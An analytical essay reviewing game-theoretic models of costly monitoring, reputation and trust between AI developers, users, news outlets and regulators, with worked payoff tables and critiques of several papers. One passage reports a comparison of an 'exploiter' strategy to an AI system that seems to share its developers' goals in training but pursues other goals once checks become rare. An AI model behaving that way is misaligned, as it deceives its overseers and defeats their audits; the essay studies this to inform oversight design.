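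In two later models, reporting can persist even though it is costly. *Social Norms of Cooperation with Costly Reputation Building* (Santos, Pacheco and Santos, 2018) has the recipient do the reporting and lets the donor anticipate whether she will. Donors can then learn to help only recipients who have a good reputation and are likely to report, so reporting benefits the recipient. In a population of 50, where help was worth 5 to the recipient and cost the donor 1, this sustained high cooperation under two norms. Under stern judging, people keep a good reputation by helping the good and refusing the bad, and lose it otherwise. Simple standing also lets them keep it when they help the bad. With stern judging, some cooperation survived even when reporting cost 20% as much as helping and donors misjudged about one recipient in ten.

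This could work on a platform where sellers can see which buyers write reviews, but I would not expect it to help the press much.

A developer that recognises a journalist's account can give it a safer product than other users get. This makes the outlet's reporting less accurate, no matter how hard the outlet works.

*Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment* (Sasaki, Okada and Nakai, 2016) models a reputation system funded by fees collected in advance. Everyone can pay the fee, and those who pay refuse to help anyone who hasn't. Paying is then stable as long as the fee is less than roughly the benefit of being helped minus the cost of helping. With a benefit of 1.5, a helping cost of 1 and a fee of 0.3, about 61.5% of starting points led to a population of payers. But this requires someone willing to turn away non-payers, and an AI developer will sell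 to people who don't pay for news. A government could charge every user instead, but then users would not be relying on the press alone.

### Outlets that compete

In *Voting by Hands Promotes Institutionalised Monitoring in Indirect Reciprocity* (Nakamura and Dieckmann, 2016), the outlets themselves adapt. Two monitors sell information about people's reputations. Each sets a fee, decides what share of encounters to observe, and makes up reports on the rest at no cost. Clients compare how well they do with each monitor, and the less popular monitor copies its rival.

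Under stern judging or simple standing, honest monitoring could grow from nothing, as long as enough people already based their help on reputation. Competition also had to be strong, with clients switching monitors faster than they changed their own behaviour. When monitors rated every refusal to help as bad, they ruined the reputations of people who had rightly refused to help cheats. Monitoring then dwindled and defectors took over.

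For AI products, this suggests that dissatisfied readers have to find a better outlet before they give up reading altogether. They also have to recognize which outlet is better, which is hard if the harm from an unsafe product takes years to appear.

In Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, who also include regulators, commentators can investigate or guess. A correct recommendation improves their reputation and a wrong one damages it, but only when users follow recommendations. From their payoffs, investigating is worthwhile if it costs less than

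(share of users who follow) × (chance that a guess is wrong) × (gain from being right + loss from being wrong).

Suppose the gain and the loss are both 1 and guesses are wrong half the time. A commentator should then spend up to 1 on investigating if all users follow, but only 0.3 if 30% do.

Balabanova and colleagues keep the chance of a wrong guess fixed, which favours the press. If 95% of developers are safe, a commentator who recommends everything without investigating is wrong only 5% of the time. Investigating is then worth at most 0.1, even if all users follow the commentator. So commentators, like readers, have less reason to check as the market becomes safer. The model also gives users no option to adopt blindly, so it can't be used to study what happens when they lose interest in recommendations.

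### Errors that lean one way

In the model, the good outlet is equally likely to misjudge a safe developer and an unsafe one, but real outlets often lean towards enthusiasm or suspicion. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues propose a future version of the model in which an outlet starts with an opinion of all developers and corrects it only when it discovers the truth about one of them.

The payoffs above are enough to work out a simple case. Suppose three outlets each discover the truth 80% of the time, and differ in what they do otherwise. With ε = 0.6:

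| When it finds nothing, the outlet | Recommends safe products | Recommends unsafe products | Reading pays when the safe share is between | User's payoff at the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| recommends the product | 100% | 20% | 35% and 88% | 2.8 |
| tosses a coin | 90% | 10% | 29% and 83% | 2.3 |
| warns against it | 80% | 0% | 19% and 79% | 1.9 |

The limits on ε and c are the same for all three outlets because they depend only on the gap between the two recommendation rates, which is always 80 percentage points. Bias does affect where the market ends up. The suspicious outlet is useful even when few developers are safe, so it can revive a market that the enthusiastic one could not. But a critical press is not always the better regulator, because the suspicious outlet's false alarms drive readers away sooner and more developers end up unsafe.

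Deception is more dangerous than bias. *Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity* distinguishes misinformation caused by incomplete observation or honest mistakes from misinformation that a sender uses to gain an advantage. Suppose unsafe developers learn to fool the coin-tossing outlet into recommending half of their products instead of a tenth. The gap then falls from 80 points to 40, and both limits halve, to 0.96 for ε and 1.6 for c.

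Deception, unlike honest mistakes, might become more common as more people read an outlet, because an unsafe developer gains more by fooling it. The gain is 0.5 per potential customer when 31% of users read the outlet and 1.6 when everyone does.

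## Repeated partners who must pay to see each other's moves

A café that buys beans from the same supplier every week can respond to a bad delivery by treating the supplier less generously the next week. Because both sides expect to meet again, the café doesn't need news media or a reputation system. But someone has to open the sacks to find out whether the delivery was bad, and this takes time even when the beans are good.

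Most models of repeated games leave out the cost of seeing a partner's moves. When this cost is included, the best-known strategy for cooperation is no longer stable, and a more trusting one does better.

### Tit-for-Tat with a bill for every look

A Tit-for-Tat player cooperates in the first round and then does whatever her partner did in the round before. The strategy won both tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980. She has to know her partner's last move to copy it, so Han and colleagues charge her ε in every round. Each pair plays r = 50 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the partner 2 (R = 1, S = −1, T = 2, P = 0).

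Two Tit-for-Tat players earn R − ε each per round. A constant defector who turns up among them gets T in the first round and P in the r − 1 rounds after that. Tit-for-Tat therefore holds out against constant defection only if

ε < R − [T + (r − 1)P] / r.

With 50 rounds, the limit on the cost of a look is 0.96, almost as much as a round of mutual cooperation is worth. The limit falls to 0.6 with five rounds and to zero with two.

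This limit applies once Tit-for-Tat is established. Becoming established is harder, because a Tit-for-Tat player among defectors loses 1 in the first round and then ε on each of 50 looks at a partner who never changes. If looking is free, Tit-for-Tat earns more than defection once 2% of the population plays it. That threshold rises to 28% at ε = 0.25 and 53% at ε = 0.5.

Unconditional cooperators are a worse problem. In a population of Tit-for-Tat players, they earn 1 per round and never pay to see a partner's move, so they always out-earn Tit-for-Tat by the price of looking, ε, however small that price is. Once they are common, a defector earns 2 from each of them in every round.

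In a finite population, the slide from Tit-for-Tat through unconditional cooperation to defection can be slow. With 100 players, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.25, a lone unconditional cooperator takes over a Tit-for-Tat population with probability 2.7%, compared with 1% for a neutral newcomer. A lone defector then takes over the unconditional cooperators with probability 9.7%.

### Careful trust, and a strategy built to exploit it

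Han and colleagues designed careful trust to keep the protection of Tit-for-Tat without paying to check every round. In their exact version, which they call trust-based cooperation or TUC, a careful truster starts with Tit-for-Tat and keeps a score of her partner's cooperative moves minus his defections. When the score reaches a threshold θ, she cooperates without checking in most rounds and checks with probability p. (In this section, p is this checking probability, not the share of honest partners.) If a check reveals a defection, she goes back to Tit-for-Tat for the rest of the relationship.

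With θ = 3 and p = 0.25, she checks a cooperative partner 3 + 0.25 × 47 = 14.75 times in 50 rounds on average, which is 29.5% as often as Tit-for-Tat. Because she checks less, the limit on ε against constant defection rises from 0.96 to 3.25.

Careful trust helps much less when cooperation is rare. A careful truster never comes to trust a constant defector, so she pays to see his every move, just as a Tit-for-Tat player does. At ε = 0.25, the share needed to do better than defection falls only from 28% to 23%.

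Anyone who stops checking invites a particular kind of cheat. Han and colleagues include one, trust-based defection or TUD, which I will call the exploiter. He cooperates and checks until the score reaches the same threshold, and from then on he always defects. The table gives what the player in each row earns over 50 rounds with the partner in each column, at ε = 0.25:

| | Unconditional cooperator | Constant defector | Tit-for-Tat | Careful truster | Exploiter |
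|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 50 | −50 | 50 | 50 | −44 |
| **Constant defector** | 100 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Tit-for-Tat** | 37.5 | −13.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 | −10.5 |
| **Careful truster** | 46.3 | −13.5 | 46.3 | 46.3 | −12.5 |
| **Exploiter** | 96.25 | −13.5 | 4.25 | 10.25 | 2.25 |

An exploiter who meets a careful truster earns 1 − 0.25 in each of the first three rounds, or 2.25 in total. Then he starts defecting. She checks one round in four, so it takes her four rounds on average to catch him, and he earns 2 in each. After that she defects too, and he earns nothing for the remaining 43 rounds. His total is 10.25, while another careful truster in his place would have earned 46.3. Defecting earns him 4 more than cooperating would have over those four rounds, but he loses what he could have earned by cooperating for the rest of the game.

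The careful truster ends up with −12.5, but only 4 of her losses come from the betrayal itself. She loses another 10.75 by checking a partner she already knows is a cheat, because a Tit-for-Tat player never stops checking. A real café would find another supplier, so the model overstates the loss from one bad partner when leaving is possible.

Perret and colleagues compare the exploiter to an AI system that appears to share its developers' goals during training but pursues other goals once they stop watching it closely. The checking cost then represents the cost of auditing the system. The comparison is apt, but the payoffs in the table may not fit AI systems. Each round of betrayal lowers the truster's payoff by 1, which she can earn back in a single round with a better partner. If one betrayal could do damage that took 100 good rounds to repair, four undetected rounds of betrayal would be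 ruinous, and a check that only discovered the damage afterwards would be of little use.

### How rarely can a careful truster check?

The expected number of betrayed rounds is roughly 1/p, so halving the checking rate doubles the exposure. Suppose that a share u of partners are exploiters, that each betrayed round costs L, and that the truster drops a partner as soon as she catches him. After the threshold there are n rounds left. She pays about pεn to check each honest partner and loses about L/p to each exploiter. The total is smallest when

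p = √( uL / ((1 − u)εn) ).

With L = 1, ε = 0.25 and n = 47, she should check 15% of rounds if a fifth of partners are exploiters, and 7% if a twentieth are. If checking costs four times as much, she should check half as often. As exploiters disappear, the best rate falls towards zero, the same trap in which homeowners stopped screening roofers once most were honest.

In the simulations of Han and colleagues, careful trust was also most common at an intermediate checking rate whenever checking had a cost, ε. When careful trusters checked too rarely, Tit-for-Tat won at low ε, exploiters at intermediate ε and constant defectors at high ε. Adding careful trusters and exploiters to the population could even reduce cooperation when ε was low and the trusters almost never checked, since Tit-for-Tat players would have caught the exploiters.

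Neither θ nor p evolves in these models, which favours careful trust. In a population of careful trusters, anyone who checks slightly less earns slightly more, so the checking rate should drift down. Exploiters can invade once that rate drops below about 3.5%, according to the payoff formulas.

Han and colleagues assume that the exploiter knows exactly when his partner will start checking less often, which works against careful trust. They point out that a real exploiter might have to spend resources to find this out, and that users would do well not to reveal it.

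### What the price of looking did in the simulations

With 100 players and β = 0.1, careful trust was the most common strategy for ε between 0 and about 0.3. At ε = 0, the population divided its time between careful trust and Tit-for-Tat. As the cost of checking rose, Tit-for-Tat declined first, and at high costs the population spent most of its time in constant defection. Thresholds of 5 and 10 gave similar results, although a threshold of 10 raises careful trust's checking costs to 40% of Tit-for-Tat's.

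Careful trust loses its lead near ε = 0.3, although it can withstand constant defectors up to ε = 3.25. The higher limit applies only to defectors who arrive in a population of careful trusters. In practice, unconditional cooperators replace the careful trusters first, helped by earning 0.295ε more per round, and defectors then replace the cooperators. A single unconditional cooperator takes over a population of careful trusters with probability 1.4% at ε = 0.25 and 1.9% at ε = 0.5. A single careful truster takes over a population of defectors with probability 1.2% at ε = 0.25 and 0.6% at ε = 0.5. As ε rises, the population therefore leaves careful trust more often and returns to it less often, long before defectors can invade it directly.

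Even so, adding the two trust strategies raised cooperation at every price Han and colleagues tried in this comparison, including prices near 1, which is the cost of cooperating. The gain was small at low prices because Tit-for-Tat already did well there.

They also varied the stakes with a factor γ that multiplies R, S, T and P but leaves ε unchanged, so the cost of checking is smaller relative to the payoffs when the stakes are higher. For pairs who met for only 20 rounds, careful trust did best at intermediate stakes.

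The failure at low importance comes from the cost of checking. At γ = 0.1, a round of mutual cooperation is worth 0.1, and a careful truster spends about 0.09 of that on checking. She is left with slightly less than a constant defector would earn among careful trusters.

At γ = 1,000, exploiters took over almost completely. Han and colleagues attribute this to the huge reward for defecting once against a cooperator, who has little chance to recover in a short relationship. The table also implies that exploiters keep others out by cooperating with each other for three rounds, which is enough when checking costs relatively little. If pairs meet for 20 rounds, a lone Tit-for-Tat player among exploiters has less than one chance in 400 million of taking over. With 100 rounds the chance is about one in eight, because a few Tit-for-Tat players who find each other then earn so much more. In the simulations,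 longer relationships restored careful trust when importance was high.

I am cautious about reading this as a warning against trust in multimillion-dollar deals. Players copy each other based on differences in payoff, so multiplying all payoffs by 1,000 has the same effect as making players 1,000 times as sensitive to those differences. The simulations therefore can't separate the effect of high stakes from the effect of players almost always copying whoever earns more.

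### When the temptation is weaker

Perret and colleagues extended the analysis to two milder games. They fixed R = 1 and P = 0 and varied the other two payoffs.

In the Snowdrift game (T > 1 > S > 0), defecting against a cooperator still gives the highest payoff, but cooperating alone is better than mutual defection. Two drivers stuck behind the same snowdrift would each like the other to shovel, but each would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. The Stag Hunt (1 > T > 0 > S) is a coordination problem. The best response to a cooperator is to cooperate, but a player who cooperates risks being the only one who does.

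Charging 0.25 for each look at a partner's move reduced the frequency of Tit-for-Tat in all three games. The reduction was largest in the Stag Hunt, but cooperation fell less there than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a Stag Hunt, Tit-for-Tat players are needed mainly to get cooperation started. Unconditional cooperators can then take over, and they are safe from defectors without paying to look. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Tit-for-Tat players have to do the cooperating themselves, so the players who sustain cooperation also bear the cost of looking.

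Careful trust was common in all three games. It increased cooperation most where the temptation to defect was high, and little or not at all in the Stag Hunt as long as nobody made mistakes. Perret and colleagues infer that making checks cheaper would increase cooperation less in coordination problems than in stricter dilemmas. A regulator who subsidises audits should therefore first ask whether firms gain by defecting on cooperative partners.

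### Mistakes that nobody sees

So far players have always done what they intended, but Perret and colleagues also let each player do the opposite by mistake with some probability. One mistake is enough to start a chain of retaliation between two Tit-for-Tat players. Careful trusters miss most mistakes because they aren't checking their partner's move when those mistakes happen.

Suppose each player slips in 2% of rounds. A Tit-for-Tat pair can expect its first slip, and the retaliation that follows, after about 25 rounds. Once two careful trusters trust each other, a slip matters only if the partner checks that round. If they check with probability p = 0.25, one partner catches the other's slip about once in 100 rounds. At p = 0.04, this happens about once in 600 rounds.

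In the simulations, mistakes made constant defection more common and careful trust less common in every game, but careful trust remained frequent at an error rate of 5%. It still contributed to cooperation at error rates of up to 10%. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this contribution was largest at error rates of 2% to 3%. In the Stag Hunt, it appeared only when players made mistakes that careful trust could overlook.

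The trusters in this model never forgive a defection they have seen. Perret and colleagues note that letting partners rebuild trust could increase long-run cooperation but might also invite exploiters back, though an exploiter would first have to cooperate for a long time to regain trust.

Lowering the later checking rate from 0.25 to 0.04 increased cooperation in the Snowdrift and Stag Hunt games and reduced it in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The payoff formulas may explain the difference. The next table uses the payoffs above for the Prisoner's Dilemma and illustrative payoffs for the other two games, again with ε = 0.25, 50 rounds and no mistakes. The last column shows what share of a population of careful trusters and exploiters must be careful trusters before they earn more than exploiters.

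| Game (T, S) | Later checking rate | Careful truster with her own kind | Exploiter with a careful truster | Careful truster with an exploiter | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma (2, −1) | 0.25 | 46.3 | 10.25 | −12.5 | 29% |
| | 0.04 | 48.8 | 44.9 | −25.5 | 88% |
| Snowdrift (1.4, 0.4) | 0.25 | 46.3 | 7.9 | −6.9 | 19% |
| | 0.04 | 48.8 | 32.1 | 4.4 | none |
| Stag Hunt (0.6, −0.4) | 0.25 | 46.3 | 4.7 | −10.1 | 23% |
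| | 0.04 | 48.8 | 15.0 | −12.7 | 31% |

At a checking rate of 0.04, an exploiter in the Prisoner's Dilemma goes undetected for 21 rounds on average instead of four. A lone exploiter still earns a little less than the careful trusters around him, but exploiters earn more if chance brings them to 12% of the population. With 100 players, a single exploiter has a 1.6% chance of taking over, up from 0.13%. In exchange for this risk, the truster saves about 2.5 points per relationship on checking.

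In the Snowdrift game, a betrayed truster still gets 0.4 per round, but she would get 0 after catching the cheat and retaliating. At the lower checking rate, she even does better against exploiters than they do against each other. The case for checking less is weaker in the Stag Hunt, because exploiters become slightly harder to displace. But defecting against a cooperator never benefits the defector there, however long it goes unnoticed, and the lower rate spares trusters both checks and quarrels over honest mistakes.

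### Theorems in which any price is low enough

Game theorists who study repeated play between rational partners reach a much more hopeful conclusion. Their folk theorems show that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives everyone more than they could secure alone. The original theorems assumed that players see each other's moves for free.

Ben-Porath and Kahneman (2003), in *Communication in repeated games with costly monitoring*, proved that players who can make public announcements can come close to full efficiency even when looking is expensive, provided they care enough about the future. A small calculation shows how patience can make up for the price. Suppose only one partner needs watching, and after each round there is a 98% chance of another. By defecting once he gains 1. If the other player sees it and stops cooperating, he loses 49 future rounds worth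 1 each on average. A check in slightly more than one round in 49 is therefore enough to deter him. If each look costs 10, or ten times what a round of cooperation is worth, the average bill is still only about 0.2 per round. (The 3.5% limit given earlier is higher because those formulas treat the number of rounds as fixed, and a cheat has less to lose near a known end.)

This doesn't explain why anyone would check. If the threat works, the partner always cooperates, and checking reveals nothing new. In *The folk theorem for repeated games with observation costs*, Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi (2008) study players who cannot see whether others have checked. They note that familiar strategies, such as cooperating until someone defects and then punishing them, fail because they give players no reason to check. A player does better by cooperating without checking, as an unconditional cooperator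 does.

Paying to see a partner's move is worthwhile only if the move isn't fully predictable. Partners can make their moves less predictable by occasionally defecting on purpose, with a shared understanding that what happens next depends on whether they defected. A player who hadn't looked would then not know what to do. Announcements can serve a similar purpose. If a player has to report what she saw, she may be caught guessing if she didn't look, as long as the answer isn't always the same.

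*Repeated games with observation costs*, a 2003 paper, proved an approximate folk theorem for small costs. A year later, *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games with Observation Costs* extended the result to costs of any size, without requiring players to talk to each other. The main condition is that the game's possible payoffs vary enough for players to reward or punish one player separately from the rest.

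None of this contradicts the simulations. The theorems hold when players are patient enough, while a simulated pair plays only 50 rounds, or 20. The theorems also assume that every player knows the whole plan, expects the others to follow it and can work out that they wouldn't gain by deviating. The simulated players copy whoever earns more, without knowing any of this. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by deviating, but if a player can stop looking and do just as well, the habit of looking can still disappear by chance.

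The theorems also don't show how a population would reach such an arrangement. Universal defection is also an equilibrium of the same game. A lone careful truster among defectors loses 13.5 points over 50 rounds in the table above, and a player with a more elaborate plan would need partners who shared it. The theorems prove that cooperation is possible even when checks are expensive, but this is much weaker than proving that it will evolve.

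### People who can buy a look

Perret and colleagues cite two laboratory studies of paid monitoring, both based on the trust game. In *Trust, but verify?*, Goeschl and Jarke (2014) had 152 people play 12 rounds in fixed pairs. In each round, the first player could either take a safe option that gave both players 15 tokens or trust the second player, who then chose whether to split the proceeds or keep them.

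The experiment had three versions. In one, the first player always learned what her partner had done. In another, she had to ask, but asking was free. In the last, asking cost a third of what she gained in a round when her partner rewarded her trust. If she didn't ask, she learned neither his choice nor her own earnings from that round until the game ended. Her partner knew that she could ask, but not whether she did.

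When looking was free, first players looked at every action. When they had to pay, they looked at about half, often in the early rounds and only sporadically later. This resembles careful trust quite closely. A careful truster with a threshold of 3 and a later checking rate of 0.25 would check 44% of 12 rounds.

Players trusted no less in the two versions where they had to ask to see each other's moves. In the baseline, first players trusted about two-thirds of the time until a sharp drop in the last two rounds. When players had to pay to look, total earnings were no lower, even after subtracting the cost of looking, but second players received a larger share. The price of information seems to have affected who benefited from trust more than how much players trusted.

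Another possible explanation for the decline in checking is that everyone knew the game would end after 12 rounds. The number of later decisions a check could guide fell from ten in round 2 to none in round 12, so even a player who never came to trust her partner would have reason to check less over time. A game with a random end would separate the two explanations. In the free version, people kept looking when they had no decisions left to make, so they must also have had reasons to look other than guiding later decisions.

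In *The social cost of gathering information for trust decisions*, Ma, Sanfey and Ma (2020) studied how people check a stranger's past behaviour before a one-off deal. In each of 240 trials, their 37 participants could keep €6 or hand it to a trustee, who would receive four times as much and either return half or keep everything. Before deciding, a participant could turn over up to 25 tiles, each showing whether the trustee had repaid an earlier investor. Tiles cost 5 cents each in half of the trials and were free in the other half.

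Participants turned over fewer tiles when they had to pay, but the price had no detectable effect on whether they invested. It was sensible to turn over fewer tiles. The trustees, who were in fact simulated, repaid with a probability of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%, each equally common. For someone who knew this, learning a trustee's exact probability would be worth €1.80 on average, and the first tile alone would provide €1.40 of that. The other 24 tiles together could add at most €0.40 and would cost €1.20.

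If a partner's character is fixed, the truster has good reason to check early and then stop, because later checks teach her less. This doesn't hold for an exploiter, who cooperates only while he is being checked. Later checks limit how long he can cheat, so a truster who considers only how much she is still learning would stop checking too soon.

Ma and colleagues also tested how people decide that they have seen enough. In the best-fitting model, people kept checking until their uncertainty about the trustee fell to a tolerable level. The worst-fitting of the four models had people stop once good moves outnumbered bad ones, or bad outnumbered good, by a set margin. The careful truster in the evolutionary models uses almost exactly this kind of margin to decide when to trust. The simulated strategy may therefore match people's pattern of checking but not the way they arrive at it.

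Participants turned over fewer tiles in trials where they believed the trustee would later find out how many they had checked. This happened mainly when checking was free. Most thought that a trustee who learned of the extra checks would become less likely to repay. Checking may therefore offend the trustee, and cheaper inspection tools would not remove that problem. The café owner may prefer to open the sacks after the supplier has left, but if he never suspects that anyone opens them, her checks can catch him without deterring him.

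## Users and developers who meet repeatedly under a fixed penalty

A clinic that uses an AI system to summarise patient notes relies on the same developer every day. Like the café owner, the clinic can stop using the product if it turns out to be bad. But the clinic and the developer have different things to gain, and the developer may also have to answer to a regulator. Bashir and colleagues combine these features in *Trust or Check?*, which they first called *Trust as Monitoring*. Users and developers meet for r rounds, and the costs ε, c and v work as before.

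### Five kinds of user

Developers are either safe or unsafe for the whole relationship. Users have five strategies. Blind trust, refusal and Tit-for-Tat work as before, with adopting in place of cooperating. Under careful trust (TUA in the paper), users begin trusting after three safe rounds in a row, then check the developer in a quarter of rounds. Under the new strategy, careful distrust (DtG), users play Tit-for-Tat until the developer has been unsafe three times in a row, then keep refusing and check the developer in only a quarter of rounds.

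An unsafe product gives the user μ times the benefit of a safe one. If μ is negative, the product harms her, and her loss ℓ is −μ·b_u. If μ is positive, she still gains from it, but less than from a safe product.

The main example has b_u = b_c = 4, c = 0.5, v = 0.1, μ = −0.2 and r = 10. An unsafe product therefore costs the user 0.8, and the penalty is only a fifth of what the developer saves by skipping safety. On average, each round earns:

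| User's strategy | User, with safe developer | Safe developer | User, with unsafe developer | Unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind trust | 4 | 3.5 | −0.8 | 3.9 |
| Refusal | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-Tat | 4 − ε | 3.5 | −0.08 − ε | 0.39 |
| Careful trust | 4 − 0.475ε | 3.5 | −0.08 − ε | 0.39 |
| Careful distrust | 4 − ε | 3.5 | −0.08 − 0.475ε | 0.39 |

All three kinds of user who check adopt an unsafe product once and then refuse it for the other nine rounds, so the user's loss and the developer's income are both a tenth of what they would be if the user adopted it every round. The figure 0.475 is the number of checks per round. It comes from checking in the first three rounds and then in a quarter of the remaining seven, which makes 4.75 checks in ten rounds.

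### A few users who check can discipline a developer

If a share g of users check and the rest trust blindly, a safe developer earns 3.5 and an unsafe one earns 3.9 − 3.51g. The safe developer earns more once g is above 11.4%, so up to about 89% of users can get safe products without checking.

Repetition is what gives so few users so much influence. An unsafe developer loses nine rounds of business with every user who checks. If all users check, safety pays as long as

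c < b_c − (b_c − v)/r.

This limit equals the penalty, 0.1, in a single encounter, and rises to 2.05 with two rounds and 3.61 with ten. The paper's formula implies that longer relationships make cooperation easier to sustain whenever a developer's benefit from adoption exceeds its cost of safety. Bashir and colleagues write the opposite, that longer relationships make cooperation harder to sustain without sufficient penalties.

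Users who refuse give developers no incentive to be safe, because they treat safe and unsafe developers alike. Users who trust blindly at least expose an unsafe developer to the penalty. If the users who don't check refuse instead of trusting blindly, 13.9% of users must check before developers do better by being safe. This share is close to the one needed under blind trust only because the penalty is small.

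### When checking is worth the user's money

Careful trust beats blind trust only if enough developers are unsafe. The unsafe share must exceed about 7% at ε = 0.1 and 52% at ε = 0.5.

But once half of developers are unsafe, careful distrust is the better way to check. Careful trust saves checks on safe developers and careful distrust saves the same number on unsafe ones, so the better choice between them depends on which kind of developer is more common. Tit-for-Tat saves checks on neither and is never the best choice when checking is costly.

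| Checking cost ε | Blind trust is best when the unsafe share is | Careful trust is best | Careful distrust is best | Refusal is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | below 7% | 7% to 50% | 50% to 97% | above 97% |
| 0.5 | below 51% | never | 51% to 92% | above 92% |
| 1.0 | below 80% | never | 80% to 84% | above 84% |
| 1.1 | below 83% | never | never | above 83% |

As with screening, a check is worth most when blind trust and refusal both earn 0, which here happens when five in six developers are unsafe. Careful trust earns 0.6 − 0.9125ε at that point, so it can beat both only if ε is below about 0.66. The limit for careful distrust is about 1.07. With all five strategies available, careful trust is the best reply to some mix of developers only if ε is below about 0.49.

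These limits are low because the harm in the example is mild. Users gain 4 from a safe product and lose 0.8 from an unsafe one, so they can tolerate many unsafe developers. With ℓ = 6, as in the earlier screening example, careful trust at ε = 0.5 would beat blind trust once 4.6% of developers were unsafe, and its limit against blind trust and refusal would rise from 0.66 to about 3.2. The main example therefore doesn't show that checks are not worthwhile for a clinic whose patients could die from a bad summary.

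### Three stable outcomes, and no checking cost in any of them

Under the replicator equations, Bashir and colleagues find three outcomes that can be stable:

| Outcome | Stable when |
|---|---|
| All users refuse, all developers are unsafe | μ < 0 |
| All users trust blindly, all developers are unsafe | μ > 0 and v < c |
| All users trust blindly, all developers are safe | v > c |

The second outcome requires a product that is unsafe but still useful to the person who adopts it. Users have no reason to refuse the product or check it, since checking could only lead them to give up something useful. In runs with μ = 0.2, adoption was high even without trust strategies, and developers were safe only when the penalty was strong. The model counts only the user's own gains, so this category would also include a product that helps its user but harms other people.

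Safe and widely adopted AI is stable exactly when v is larger than c. If every user trusts blindly and every developer is safe, a developer that switches to cutting corners saves c and loses v, even if no user checks. The cost of a check doesn't affect this condition, as long as it is above zero.

The paper's abstract adds a second condition, that "users can still afford to monitor at least occasionally", and says that regulation alone is insufficient. The stability conditions support neither claim. When v is greater than c, a population of users who never check is stable at any ε, and any user who checked would earn less than the rest.

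In the earlier models, complete safety didn't last because users stopped checking. A penalty that doesn't depend on users checking removes the problem, but only because enforcement in this model costs nothing and never lapses.

The abstract has a better case if we ask how a population gets to the good outcome in the first place.

### What cheap checks do when the penalty is large enough

When v = 1, twice the safety cost, and μ remains at −0.2, universal refusal with unsafe developers is still stable, so the outcome a population reaches again depends on its starting point.

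When users either trust blindly or refuse to adopt, adoption grows if more than one in six developers is safe, and safe development spreads if more than half of users adopt (the threshold is c/v).

Bashir and colleagues list the point where the two thresholds meet among their possible resting points. Behaviour near this point does not cycle, even though their formula for it contains the imaginary unit i, which normally indicates cycles. The point exists only when v is larger than c, so another factor in the formula, the square root of c − v, is also imaginary, and the product of the two is real. The payoffs confirm that the point is a saddle, from which nearly every small disturbance leads towards one of the stable outcomes.

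Now let the adopters be careful distrusters. Each of them rewards safety much more strongly than a blind truster does, so far fewer are needed, and they lose less to unsafe developers:

| Who adopts while the rest refuse | Share of users needed before safety pays | Share of safe developers needed before adopting pays |
|---|---|---|
| Blind trusters | 50% | 16.7% |
| Careful distrusters, ε = 0.1 | 13.5% | 3.2% |
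| Careful distrusters, ε = 0.5 | 13.5% | 8.3% |
| Careful distrusters, ε = 1 | 13.5% | 15.6% |

If checking costs little, it can revive a market in which only 4% of developers are safe and 14% of users will try a product at all. Once most developers are safe, users who trust blindly earn more than those who check, and so replace them. The penalty then keeps developers safe after checking has disappeared, so users don't have to stay vigilant for ever.

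At ε = 1 hardly any advantage remains on the users' side, and above 1.07 careful distrusters need more safe developers than blind trusters do. Cheaper checks therefore help a regulator little when the penalty is strong and people already use the market, but a lot when the market has collapsed.

### When safety costs more than the penalty

In the main example, v is 0.1 and c is 0.5, so the safe outcome is not stable. When μ is negative, the only stable outcome in the list is the one in which everyone refuses, but a population does not necessarily reach it.

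Bashir and colleagues derive 17 candidate resting points and exclude three as impossible. All three combine blind trusters with users who check, but the payoffs imply that they exist when c is above v, μ is negative and checking lowers a user's payoff only slightly. For one, the paper gives a negative share of careful trusters, but the correct share is 11.4%, the same figure as before, because the shares of users must add up to 1. For another, it gives a safe share above 100%, which would be true only if unsafe products benefited users.

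When ε, the payoff lost to checking, is 0.1, the relevant point has 11.4% careful trusters, 88.6% blind trusters and 92.9% safe developers. Users earn about 3.7 each, compared with 4 if every product were safe and nobody checked. At ε = 0.5, careful distrusters replace careful trusters at the same 11.4% share, but only 49% of developers are safe and users earn about 1.6. Raising ε leaves the amount of checking unchanged and makes fewer developers safe, as it did when users screened strangers.

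Near such a point the population cycles, much as it does in the earlier models. In the paper's numerical runs, developers quickly became uniformly safe at the lowest checking cost. At ε = 0.5, behaviour was periodic. Blind trust was usually the most common strategy, and developers swung between complete safety and none. At ε = 1, blind trust spread first, then refusal replaced it and safety collapsed.

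The last result fits the table of best replies. At ε = 1, checking is worthwhile only when 80% to 84% of developers are unsafe. A population moving through the loop crosses that range quickly, and above it the best reply is to refuse.

The replicator equations describe people who only copy and never experiment, so real markets may not keep looping as the model does. *The Stabilisation of Equilibria in Evolutionary Game Dynamics through Mutation* (2019) explains that, after a suitable adjustment, these equations preserve volume. A cloud of nearby starting points may stretch but cannot shrink, so a mixed state cannot attract nearby states. The cloud can shrink if there is mutation, meaning that some individuals keep switching strategy at random. A mixed state can then be stable, although this is not guaranteed.

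In this game, a small flow of users and developers trying the other strategy is enough to turn the loops into a spiral towards the resting point, at least in a market with only blind trusters and careful trusters. At ε = 0.1, such a market would settle near 93% safe developers, even though the penalty is only a fifth of the safety cost. This result resembles none of the paper's three outcomes, but it may be more realistic than any of them, since in most markets a few customers check and a few sellers cheat.

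### Small populations that copy with mistakes

Bashir and colleagues also studied 100 users and 100 developers who imitate each other with β = 0.1 and rarely experiment. Without the two trust strategies, Tit-for-Tat was the main strategy among users of safe products, and it declined as checks became more expensive. When those two strategies were available, careful trust and careful distrust led as long as ε was below about 0.2. At ε = 0.5 and ε = 1 they lost their advantage, and users either refused or trusted blindly, depending on the penalty.

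The payoff table and these settings imply the following long-run shares of time:

| Penalty v | Checking cost ε | Users refuse, developers unsafe | Users trust blindly, developers safe | Users check, developers safe | Developers safe, in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 21% | 6% | 69% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 80% | 3% | 14% | 17% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1% | 41% | 58% | 99% |
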